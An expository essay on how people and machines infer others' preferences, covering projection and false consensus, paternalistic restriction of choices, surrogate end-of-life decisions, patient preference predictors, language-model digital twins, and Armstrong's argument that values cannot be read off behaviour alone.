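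By the same argument, other people's attitudes are evidence about how one should behave oneself. Judges should therefore drift towards the people they observe. In the simplest case,

new attitude = old attitude + λ × (estimated attitude of the other person − old attitude)

where λ is between 0 and 1.

To test both ideas, Devaine and Daunizeau had 56 people choose between small, easy rewards and larger ones that required a wait, a physical effort or a risk. The participants then predicted the choices of a "previous participant", which was really a computer program, and finally faced the original choices again. Their own attitudes accounted for 29% to 38% of the variation in their first guesses about the program. They did better in the first five predictions when the program shared their attitude than when it didn't. By the last five of the 40 predictions, this difference had disappeared.

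Projection wore off here but persisted in the snack experiment, possibly because the tasks differed. The programs here never chose at random, participants always learned the program's real choice, and a single trait explained all of each program's choices. The snack learners had to remember 20 separate answers from unreliable feedback. Ben's task is probably closer to theirs, because Ana doesn't always choose the same dessert and one trait is unlikely to explain all her choices.

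After watching a program that was more or less impatient, cautious or lazy than they were, participants also tended to drift towards its preferences. The evidence for this drift is less clear than the evidence for projection. People who started out especially averse to waiting, effort or risk did not shift significantly more after watching a program unlike themselves than after watching one like themselves, so chance fluctuation may explain part of their change. A model with both projection and drift best fitted the choices of about 58% of people, and one with projection alone best fitted those of about 27%.

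Because of this drift, the result can depend on when researchers record the judge's own preference. If Ben rates his liking for fruit only after weeks of lunches with Ana, he may already have moved towards what he thinks she likes. His taste would then match his verdict because the verdict had changed it, and the match would appear in the equation as projection. Including Ana's report wouldn't fix this, since Ben drifts towards his estimate of her, which may be wrong. Tarantola and colleagues avoided the problem by recording tastes before the learning began, which isn't possible with couples who have already lived together for years.

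### Starting from oneself and adjusting

A common explanation of projection is anchoring and adjustment, in which judges start from their own answer and move away from it, but usually not far enough. Rodríguez Aramendía and Kaplan (2026), in *The emergence of egocentric biases when comparing others*, tested this explanation with 118 people in two experiments. Participants rated how likely they were to do everyday things, such as eating spicy food or cycling to work, then answered the same questions about two fictitious individuals and two groups, city dwellers and village dwellers. The longer they took to rate somebody else, the further the rating was from their own. Gradual adjustment would produce this pattern, but it could also occur if people need more time to think about tastes unlike theirs.

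In the next task, the participants' own preferences were irrelevant. For example, they learned that a stranger did some activity "more" than an individual they had rated 6. The task defined "more" as halfway from that rating to the top of the scale, so the stranger was an 8. They then had to say whether the stranger was closer to a neutral 5 or to city dwellers, whom they had rated 9. In the other experiment, the groups and the individuals swapped roles.

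The participants' own ratings still predicted how well they did, but they did slightly better when the stranger was less like them, whereas people in the snack experiment did worse when the other person's taste differed from theirs. In the fitted model, increasing the difference by one standard deviation raises a typical accuracy of about 72% by roughly one percentage point. Rodríguez Aramendía and Kaplan suggest that people confuse a stranger with themselves when the two are similar.

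The results are compatible, because a difference in taste meant different things in the two tasks. For a pair of snacks, it meant the participant's own favourite was the wrong answer. On the rating scale, a stranger with different tastes could be above or below the participant, so the participant's own taste did not favour a particular wrong answer. The analysis was also exploratory, and the stranger's preferences came from a formula rather than a real person. It is some evidence that judges can't easily set their own preferences aside, even when these are irrelevant, but it doesn't measure how much they project onto real people.

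### Judges who can restrict other people's choices

The judges so far only guessed, but Ben also has to decide what Ana gets. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied people with this kind of power. In a Cologne laboratory, 303 "choice architects" decided which of three payment plans to offer a later participant, the "chooser". One menu was €15 in six months, €3 today plus €10 in six months, or €5 today plus €1 in six months. The architects had to leave at least one plan on the menu. They could also advise against a plan without removing it, and their decisions about the menu didn't affect their own pay.

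Ambuehl and colleagues report that, on average, the architects withheld the least patient plan 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% and the most patient one 5.1%. About 38% of the architects never withheld anything. When they restricted the menu, they said in 65% of cases that the shorter menu was better for the chooser.

Architects might project onto choosers in two ways. Those who take money early and wish they hadn't might try to protect others from the same weakness, in which case the architects who were impatient in their own choices would impose the strictest limits. Or architects might project their ideals, believing that others share their standards or ought to, in which case the patient architects would be the strictest.

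The second pattern appeared. The architects had made their own choices online three to six days earlier, in a different format, so that they would not simply try to be consistent. Among those who ever restricted a menu, the most patient let choosers take about €1.04 less on the day than the least patient did. When the architects had to pick a single plan for the chooser, the difference was about €1.59. They did not seem to be protecting people from the lure of immediate cash, since they restricted menus at least as often when every payment was a week later.

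If the results from Cologne carry over to desserts, Ben is more likely to overrule Ana's choice of cake when he is happily eating fruit than when he is struggling with a diet, even though the struggle might seem more likely to make him see temptation in her lunches. The architects' views on real policies fit the same pattern. Those who binged on alcohol more often were less supportive of a higher alcohol tax in Switzerland, where they didn't live, and smokers were less supportive of a higher tobacco tax there.

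These are overall patterns, so some architects may still have been projecting their own weaknesses. An architect who projects an ideal is also not necessarily mistaken about what the chooser wants, and may know that the chooser would like the €5 today but consider that unwise. The correlation between the architects' own patience and the limits they set can't distinguish this disapproval from a false belief about what the chooser wants.

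The architects' predictions of what people would choose from a full menu were easier to check, and they showed a false consensus effect. The least patient architects expected choosers to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient ones expected, even though both were predicting the behaviour of the same group. As a result, patient architects misjudged how strict they were. They did not expect to overrule more people than impatient architects did, but their limits would have overruled more. Of the most patient quarter of those who restricted menus, 29.5% underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter. Most architects overestimated the number.

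Still, the architects' verdicts also depended partly on the chooser. In some rounds, they learned whether choosers said they were patient or impatient, and whether they said they were happy with this or often regretted it. The architects let an impatient chooser with regrets take about €0.31 less on the day than one without. However, this information did not reduce either the false consensus effect or the projection of ideals.

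### What partners know about each other

Couples have had far more time to learn about each other than strangers in a laboratory. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over. These participants had said how important various things, such as being free of pain or choosing where to die, would be to their partner in the last months of life, and which medical treatments their partner would want. The partners had answered the same questions about their own wishes.

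Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% of people gave exactly the answer their partner had given. Some 42% were wrong about whether choosing where to die mattered to their partner at all. Yet more than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes "rather well" or "very well". Still, people who said "very well" matched about 0.7 more of the 11 general answers than those who said they knew little, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and education.

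The study measured accuracy and confidence but not projection, and even its best score, 81%, is hard to interpret without knowing the judge's own preference. That score comes from a question about forgoing life-prolonging treatment after an accident or illness from which the person was unlikely to recover their mental capacity. Of all respondents, 94.6% wanted to forgo it. If people had given their own preference as their partner's, they would have been right about 90% of the time (0.946² + 0.054²), even if couples were no more alike than strangers. About 10% of respondents said they had no idea what their partner wanted, and the rest were right about 91% of the time.

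Participants may have known their partners' wishes or reported their own. Since both partners answered for themselves, researchers could run the full test on the same survey data. Meier and colleagues are more concerned that, at home, people who feel sure of their partner's wishes may see little need to ask.

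## Reducing the judge's influence

Asking works well when the other person can answer. Imagining being in that person's position is easier, but many people overrate it. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on this method. About 68% of the people surveyed beforehand expected it to make judges more accurate. It did not do so consistently, and if anything it made them slightly less accurate. Judges did tend to project their own views less, but what they used instead was no more accurate.

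In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements. The couples had been together for ten years on average. When people received no advice, their predictions correlated with their partners' answers at 0.50. The correlation was 0.39 for those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view, and 0.81 for those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements. It was about 0.65 for people who could ask about only half of the statements, because they improved only on that half. The researchers had used statements that were unrelated to one another, so in ordinary life an answer on one subject may reveal more about the next.

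People hardly noticed the benefit. Those who had asked about everything thought they had predicted 14.8 of the 20 answers exactly, when they had predicted 8.6. Those without advice thought they had predicted 12.6, when they had predicted 4.9. Couples who had discussed all the statements also agreed with each other more than couples without advice did, possibly because the judges' own opinions had moved closer to their partners'.

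If Ben asks Ana what she wants, he doesn't have to guess what she would say, so his own love of cake can't bias the guess. But Ana has already told him that she wants to eat fruit, and he doesn't know how to interpret that. Asking her again will mostly get him the same answer in more detail.

### When one's own taste is a reasonable guess

When a judge can't ask people what they prefer, projecting the judge's own preferences onto them is sometimes a reasonable start. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, set out an argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that a person's own taste is a sample of one from the population. Suppose two people consider every percentage equally likely for the share of the population that likes pears. By the standard calculation, the one who likes pears should then expect 67% of people to like them, and the one who doesn't should expect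 33%. Both have reasoned soundly, even though at least one of their estimates must be wrong.

Judges' own tastes should matter much less once they know about other people's. If 20 strangers picked at random all like pears, the two estimates should be 96% and 91%, which shrinks the gap from 33 points to about 4.

Real judges don't adjust this well. Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, and then what percentage of adults would agree with each. On every statement, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. Some had read a warning that people's own answers distort such estimates, some saw the true percentage after each estimate, and some had both, but none of this detectably reduced the bias. In another of their experiments, students still gave their own answers too much weight even after seeing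 20 randomly chosen people all give the same answer. Telling Ben that he projects is therefore unlikely to stop him from doing it.

Whether a judge should project less depends on what he would do instead. If 70% of people prefer A to B, a judge who projects is right about a stranger 58% of the time, as in the snack example. Flipping a coin would be right 50% of the time, and always guessing A would be right 70% of the time. So a judge who knows which taste is more common should guess that one, whatever his own taste, but a judge who doesn't know is better off projecting than flipping a coin. When two people are very alike, projection can even be more accurate than trying to work out what the other person prefers. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Stephen Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had given their own.

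### When evidence corrects a bad start

More observations can quickly correct a wrong first guess. For example, a judge who doesn't know which of two tastes is more common may therefore give a stranger a 58% chance of sharing the judge's own taste and a 42% chance of having the other. If the stranger actually has the other taste, the judge might then get a signal that is right 80% of the time, such as an overheard remark. A correct signal multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 4, as in the snack experiment.

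| Correct signals so far | Odds in favour of the truth | Probability the judge gives the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 42% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 74% |
| 2 | 11.6 | 92% |
| 3 | 46 | 98% |

Some signals will be wrong and set the judge back, but on average four in five are right, so the judge eventually reaches the correct belief. Projection therefore does little lasting harm to a judge who weighs plentiful, honest feedback properly. People who learned a stranger's taste in snacks recovered from it more slowly, partly because their own favourites kept affecting their answers as well as their beliefs.

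The calculation also assumes that the signals' errors are independent. If Ana says three times that she wants fruit, each time to sound healthy, the three remarks are right or wrong together. Ben should count them as one and stop at 74%.

It fails completely for the two accounts of Ana that have troubled Ben from the beginning, that she prefers cake and that she prefers fruit but gives in to temptation. The general rule is

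new odds = old odds × P(observation | fruit, but tempted) / P(observation | prefers cake)

Under both accounts, cake at the counter has a probability of 0.8 and fruit has a probability of 0.2, so each observation multiplies the odds by 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.8 for cake, 0.2 ÷ 0.2 for fruit). If Ben starts out giving the temptation account a 42% chance and Dina gives it 10%, they will still give it 42% and 10% after a thousand lunches. More data corrects a judge's mistaken belief only where the rival beliefs lead to different predictions. Rival beliefs about Ana's tastes usually do, while rival assumptions about what counts as a lapse may not.

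### Using what most people want

Doctors face a harder version of Ben's problem when a patient can no longer speak. In most US states they turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on an earlier review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates do this. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and 2,595 surrogates predicted their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

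Shalowitz and colleagues compared the surrogates with a crude rule based on surveys of the American public, which used no information about the individual patient. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. On the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates, who had known the patients for years, 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

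Ben's own tastes can't influence such a rule, so it removes egocentric projection. In the equation used earlier to measure projection, c is zero. But b is also zero among patients in the same situation, because the rule gives the same answer for all of them, whatever they would have said. In one of the surveys behind the rule, 75% of adults would not have wanted to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so the rule is wrong about everyone who would have wanted it. The rule also repeats any mistake that most people make, which may include misjudging what life with a severe disability is like.

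In the 16 studies, surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those whom the law would have picked, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. The second finding seems to contradict the experiment with couples, and not every study supports it. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) lists studies with conflicting results. In one from 1998 with 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken with the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. In one from 2009 with 2,750 pairs, surrogates who had had informal conversations were no more accurate than the others. The results may differ because people talked about different things. Asking helped the couples only on the statements they discussed, and a surrogate who has heard only that the patient never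 wants to be a burden hasn't been told whether the patient would accept a feeding tube.

*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites another review, in which relatives were more accurate when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would. Imagining the other person's perspective didn't improve accuracy in the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, but this instruction may have helped by changing which question the surrogate answers. According to *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, people predict that others would take risks much like their own, yet choose more cautiously for others than for themselves. A surrogate may therefore know that a patient would risk surgery and still refuse it on the patient's behalf. An instruction can correct that without giving the surrogate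 any new insight into the patient.

### Predictors for individual patients

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to improve on the crude rule. It would use large surveys to relate people's treatment wishes to their traits. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) lists age, education and religious affiliation among the traits that correlate with such wishes.

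*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first working version based on machine learning. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used what a medical record would probably contain, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6%. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer is, because if 65% of people wanted resuscitation, guessing "yes" for everyone would already score 65%.

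Critics argue that even an accurate prediction doesn't respect the patient if it is based on the wishes of similar people, because the patient's own values and reasons play no part in it. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a proposal to meet this objection by training a language model further on material by or about the patient, such as emails and medical records, so that its predictions reflect that one person.

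Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies with a dilemma. If the patient's writings reveal what they would want, the family should read those passages directly, because training strips away when the patient wrote them, to whom, and whether they were joking. If the writings don't reveal it, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population, in a style that sounds like the patient. The family could not easily tell which had happened. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that shows the relevant passages word for word, with their date and source.

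The dilemma leaves out an intermediate case, in which a patient left no clear statement but dozens of faint hints that each mean little alone. Statistical methods are good at combining weak evidence, as in the example of the three 80% signals, while a relative who reads forty ambiguous emails may do it badly. The search tool also returns the interpretation to the relatives, when the predictor was supposed to reduce the influence of their own wishes. Marchegiani would probably answer that hints about a person's habits are not the same as that person's values, and that families can at least see what they are interpreting.

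The second half of the dilemma is partly an empirical claim, and researchers have tested something close to it with "digital twins", language models that are given information about one person and then answer questions as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) took people who had already answered more than 500 questions and compared their answers in 19 new studies with their twins' answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports the scores, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Twins given the full set of answers scored 0.748, only slightly more than twins given just 14 demographic facts (0.746) or a model given no information about the person (0.734). Random answers scored 0.629.

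Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results with data from a long-running German household survey. Their twins predicted 500 people's answers to 183 questions, and the best version scored 0.788. High scores are easy to get on this measure, since predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833, and guesses near the average are seldom far off. A stricter test is whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also give higher answers. That correlation reached 0.59, compared with 0.20 in the 19 studies, so these twins did capture some differences between individuals. More information about each person improved the predictions, with diminishing returns. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, again found that many models stayed close to population averages. It warns that a low average error doesn't show that a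 prediction is about the individual.

The kind of information may matter more than the amount. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies and said which they preferred, if either. Language models then predicted each annotator's later choices from up to eight earlier ones. Information about the annotator raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a model that had none. The largest gains came from the annotators' own explanations of their choices. Logs of what they clicked on and how long they looked at it often made the predictions worse. The hardest people to predict were those who often had no preference and those who disagreed with the consensus, whom a population rule also serves worst.

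No judge should expect a perfect score on such tests, because people don't always agree with themselves. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), since updated with the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5, compares 200 people's answers two weeks apart. They gave the same answer to 80% of the questions in a social survey and made the same choice in only 53% of economic games. Simulations based on interviews with these people, run twice, repeated 96% of their own survey answers and 89% of their own game choices. A simulation of Ana could therefore be far more consistent about dessert than Ana is.

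A further difficulty, as Earp and colleagues concede, is that nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who has lost the ability to decide. The patient can't confirm it, may die if doctors withhold treatment, and may have changed by the time they recover, if they do. The best available test is to try a method on people who can still speak for themselves, which shows how well it predicts their answers about an illness they are imagining.

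Families seem willing to accept this help under certain conditions. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else, and 21 supported using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. They wanted surrogates to decide how to use it, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities. The other five saw no use for it because they were trying to do what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen.

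### Choosing judges who resemble the subject

Another correction is to let judges project, but choose judges whose projections are likely to be right. Suppose 80% of a small community prefer fruit, while 70% of everyone else prefer cake. A judge from the community who guesses that a fellow member shares their taste will be right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An outsider who guesses the same way will be right 38% of the time (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), which is worse than chance.

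In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues tested how much resemblance helps real judges, though with emotions rather than preferences. They collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each of their posts expressed. Three annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race then judged each post, as did three who differed from the writer in at least two of these. Five language models from 2024 also judged the posts.

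The researchers scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the emotions the judge named that the author had also marked, and recall is the share of the emotions the author marked that the judge also named. A perfect F1 is 1.

| Judges | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
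| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

People who resembled the author identified the author's emotions slightly better than people who didn't. The models did better than both groups because they found more of the authors' emotions, but the emotions they named were correct no more often than those named by similar people. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made almost no practical difference. All the scores were low, partly because some authors' labels were hard to infer from their posts. One author introduced a pet dove in two short, cheerful sentences and marked the post as love, excitement and optimism, but a stranger would probably not have inferred all three. Others marked emotional posts as neutral. Li and colleagues treat the authors' labels as correct but acknowledge that some looked careless and that nobody else can verify what an author felt.

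A colleague of Ana's age and background might guess her tastes slightly better than Ben does. That colleague would still be projecting, but from a closer starting point. They would also be more likely to share Ana's ideas about plans, treats and regret, so a judge similar to her may be a weaker check on the assumptions they share.

### Pooling judges

A vote among many judges cancels out their individual tastes, such as one judge's love of cake and another's hatred of it, but what remains may not be knowledge of the person whose preferences are being inferred. Suppose again that 70% of people prefer A, and that randomly drawn judges vote for whatever they like themselves.

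| Who guesses | Right about people who prefer A | Right about people who prefer B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One judge | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| A majority of 3 judges | 78% | 22% | 61% |
| A majority of 11 judges | 92% | 8% | 67% |
| Anyone who always guesses A | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Each added pair of judges makes the vote more likely to match the more common taste. No single judge's taste decides the result, and overall accuracy rises, but people with the rarer taste are judged less accurately by eleven judges than by one. If Ana has the rarer taste, Ben's committee is more likely to misjudge her than Ben alone would be.

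The result is very different if the judges know something about Ana. If each judge has separate evidence that is right 70% of the time whatever she prefers, and they vote on that evidence, three judges are right 78% of the time and eleven are right 92% of the time, whether her tastes are common or rare. Ben would gain more from colleagues who have each seen Ana in a different setting than from colleagues who only like different desserts.

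A vote can also discard what individual judges notice. When Li and colleagues took a majority vote among annotators unlike the author, at least half of the posts had none of the emotions the author had marked. Single annotators from the same group had an average F1 of 0.28. With three voters, an emotion is kept only if at least two of them name it, so the vote drops any emotion that only one judge correctly noticed.

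Votes are least useful when the judges differ in their assumptions. Ben and Carl think Ana's regret shows that choosing the cake was a mistake, while Dina thinks Ana has only learned to feel guilty. Fruit wins the vote two to one. If a fourth judge agrees with Dina, the vote is tied, although nothing about Ana has changed.

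## Handing the judgement to a machine

Giving the lunches to a computer program might not free Ben from his own tastes or his colleagues' assumptions. The program has no tastes of its own, but human judgement can still get into it, as in Armstrong's example of the clickbait detector. A log of clicks can't show whether people really wanted to read what they clicked on, so the programmers have to decide that themselves. A programmer who considers celebrity gossip harmless fun would label some headlines differently from one who considers it a trap for bored people. They would build different detectors, and each would think their own was right.

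A program that learned only from behaviour would not need the programmers' examples, but the theorem applies to programs as well as people. The missing assumptions would have to come from another source, and Ana's brain seems a promising one.

### What a look inside would add

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation, which is the policy π. White-box knowledge also covers the algorithm that produces this behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels that mark parts of the algorithm as the agent's beliefs, its preferences and the process that selects its actions.

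Knowing everything about one level doesn't determine the next. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always produce the same result, so someone who sees only the results can't tell which program is running. Simplicity is a reasonable guide for choosing between them, and engineers often use whichever version works for their purpose. If Ben had a complete working model of Ana's brain, he would already know the algorithm, but he would still have to add the labels.

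Suppose the model has three modules. X and Y receive signals from Ana's eyes and send signals to Z, which moves her hand. Ben could label X "beliefs" and Y "preferences", or the other way round, because both modules have the same connections. He could also draw the boundaries differently. If he shrinks X and Y until they only pass signals along, Z does all the processing and Ana wants nothing, which is almost the indifferent planner again. If he expands Y until it fills most of the brain, whatever she does counts as what she wants. Armstrong expects simplicity to favour such divisions because they don't require anyone to specify where the real boundaries are.

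One reader objected that good boundaries make descriptions shorter. When hockey teams switch ends after the first period, an observer who has described the players' skills separately from their aims only has to swap the aims, rather than describe every player's movements again. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a description most may not be the best way to separate preferences from everything else, but he agreed that this is worth testing.

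A richer definition of "preference" would rule out some of the labels. For example, preferences are supposed to change more slowly than beliefs, so Ben could require the preference module to be the slower one. That prevents the swap, but it also affects his verdict on Ana. Her craving appears within seconds of seeing the cake, so the rule might exclude it from her preferences, which supports the temptation verdict. Yet hunger also comes and goes quickly, and few people would deny that a hungry person wants to eat. Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that one can describe this either as a preference for eating that changes with hunger or as a constant preference for eating when hungry.

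Another objection is that Ana knows what she wants, so a perfect simulation of her brain must contain that knowledge too. Ben could ask the simulation, but it would tell him that it wants fruit, as Ana already has, and he would still have to decide how to interpret the answer. Armstrong accepts that access to the brain would help, because a scientist could identify one region as involved in pleasure and another in memory. Identifying regions is already a form of labelling, but fewer further labels might then be enough.

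The brain may also contain nothing to label as a preference. Another reader suggested that preferences might be something onlookers calculate from many features of a brain, using a formula that the brain itself never uses. Doctors calculate body mass index from height and weight in much the same way.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model's preferences are in one sense easier to inspect than a person's, because its whole decision-making apparatus is open to view. The paper interprets that apparatus by relating its components to economists' models of utility, so the labels for those components come from economics rather than from the network's internal numbers.

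Finding a goal in those numbers can be hard even for a very simple system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw numbers which task the network had learned, but the program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can do the same task in many different ways. The test was harsh, since running the networks on a few examples would probably have been enough to tell them apart. But that would mean relying on behaviour again, which was supposed to be less informative than the numbers.

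### How far a few labels might go

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, people need to supply only a few labels. They label a small set of examples, D, such as "being swayed by an irrelevant number is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", and the machine forms rough categories of preference, belief and bias. The hope is that these categories let the machine learn from a much larger body of information, D′, which includes psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. A machine with a rough category of preference could learn a great deal from a novel in which somebody eats a cake and regrets it.

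Without D, the novels are only more behaviour. One of the simplest explanations of everything people have written is that they are always rational and write whatever suits their purposes, like a dishonest politician giving a speech. If so, the machine can learn from a character's regret what novelists tend to write, but nothing about mistakes. The theorem applies even if the machine also knows the policy of every human being.

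In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on what people will pay, is formally very close to a taste. For example, one shopper might pay more for chocolate after writing down a high number, and another after skipping lunch. Most people would call only the first a bias, although the two patterns are similar in form. Anchoring looks much less like other biases, such as racial bias or hindsight bias (the tendency to believe afterwards that one knew the outcome all along). A machine that groups cases by form might therefore class anchoring as a taste.

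The brain reuses its parts, which makes this more likely. Moral concerns about purity, for instance, reuse some of the emotion of disgust. The machine's categories might then fit all the labelled examples but be wrong for other cases, and each correction might help only with similar cases. Armstrong stresses that a more intelligent machine would fail too, because the labels would not contain enough information to settle the unclear cases.

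He illustrates the difficulty with a saying attributed to the Greek historian Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A machine could record this as ranking peace first, war second and civil strife last. A sensible reader would first ask whether Herodotus really said it, what wars he had known, and how warfare has changed since. To judge the answers, the reader needs some idea of what people typically want and how their experience can mislead them. That is part of the theory of mind the machine was supposed to learn from such texts.

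If people have an empathy module (E, in the earlier notation), an obvious remedy is for the machine to locate it in human brains, copy it and use the copy to do the labelling. But Armstrong sees the same two possibilities here. A few examples may be enough to isolate the human theory of mind, or that theory of mind may be so mixed up with the rest of the brain that no principled method could find it without starting from a theory of mind. To copy the part of Ben's brain that judges Ana, a machine would have to distinguish the reactions at the counter that are judgements about her from those that are his own hunger.

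### Whether wanting is like a doorknob

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that learning what people want requires anything so special. Discussing Armstrong's post *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he imagines someone's first day at a factory. Several times a day, an experienced worker says the Big Machine is "flooping" again and whacks it. The newcomer gradually learns that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise and has a loose belt and a gear out of place. The newcomer has then learned the concept without being given a definition, though some cases remain unclear even to the experienced worker.

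Byrnes thinks "wants" can be learned in the same way. A learner shown labelled examples of people who want to take a walk, braid their hair or be accepted will eventually form the general concept. Even aliens could do this, he suggests, if they also had plenty of unlabelled information about humans and modelled the world in a way at least vaguely like ours. Their particular way of learning would matter less as they got more labels. He sees no conflict with the theorem, which concerns attempts to describe people as agents pursuing a reward function. He thinks people don't fit that description in any useful sense.

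Armstrong answered that doorknobs, Byrnes's other example of an everyday concept, exist in the world even though the category has fuzzy edges, whereas goals are interpretations that people put on agents. Even someone who knew every physical fact about the universe could not tell which of two very different interpretations of the same agent was right.

The disagreement is narrow. Byrnes claims that a learner can pick up how people use the word "want", and Armstrong has himself proposed using labelled examples. But Armstrong denies that the learner would discover something that holds independently of the people who supplied the labels. The factory example helps to show the difference. If the experienced worker is wrong about which noise means trouble, everyone will find out when the Big Machine eventually breaks down, but no such breakdown would reveal Ben's mistake if he wrongly labelled Ana's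 cake as a lapse.

Byrnes also accepts that concepts learned this way have unclear cases, where a normal person asked about someone's motivation would want to know exactly what the question meant. Ana's cake may be one of them, so a machine could learn the everyday concept perfectly and still have no answer for Ben.

Armstrong tells a story about how badly a learner could go wrong. An alien observer assumes that humans, like her own species, are most sincere when speaking in public and under strong emotion. The evidence seems to support her, because people praise and obey their bosses in public and mock them only in private. When humans calmly explain her mistake, she dismisses this as polite private talk. An emotional public correction doesn't convince her either, because the humans are acting and sound insincere.

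One reader replied that a label marking calm, private statements as the ones to trust would settle the matter. Others doubted that calm speech is more sincere, because some people use strong emotion to say what they normally hold back. So humans disagree about even a single label that might save the alien from her mistake, and whoever supplies it has to take a side.

### Evidence for the two scenarios

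Large language models provide a rough test of Armstrong's idea. Developers train them to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which makes up much of D′. Developers also shape their answers with human examples and ratings, which serve as labels even if nobody has written down a definition of a preference. The writing contains labels too, since novelists often state that a character gave in to temptation.

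In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Charlie Steiner gave a reason to expect trouble from this kind of training. He argued that human values appear only in descriptions at a certain level, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. Given enough resources, a machine rewarded only for accurate predictions would come to describe people in finer detail, at a level where nothing corresponds to their values. A reader objected that people's brains also encode the world differently, yet travellers learn the values of people abroad. Steiner replied that travellers can talk to people and learn which concepts they use.

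In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how models predict people's choices and infer their preferences. The prediction tests used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles. By their standard, a perfectly rational person takes the gamble with the higher average payout. People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 and with people's choices at 0.61. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, it gave answers that were less rational and closer to people's real choices.

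The inference test used sets of sweets. Choosing a bag with one black sweet over a bag with two other sweets suggests a stronger liking for the black sweet than choosing the same bag when there is no other. Human judges had ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. The models compared the choices two at a time. A second version replaced the sweets with electric shocks, which people choose to avoid.

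| Correlation between | Sweets | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges and the best-fitting rational model | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o and the best-fitting rational model | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o and human judges | 0.97 | 0.87 |

People interpret others as more rational than they are, and GPT-4o did the same. Any program that assumed rationality would have agreed with the human judges about sweets, so that result doesn't show that GPT-4o had learned the human theory of mind. For shocks, however, GPT-4o agreed more closely with the human judges than with any of the rational models, so it may also share some of the mental shortcuts people use. Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the same choices between gambles, so the gamble results don't show that GPT-4o predicts people worse than a human judge would. The language models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

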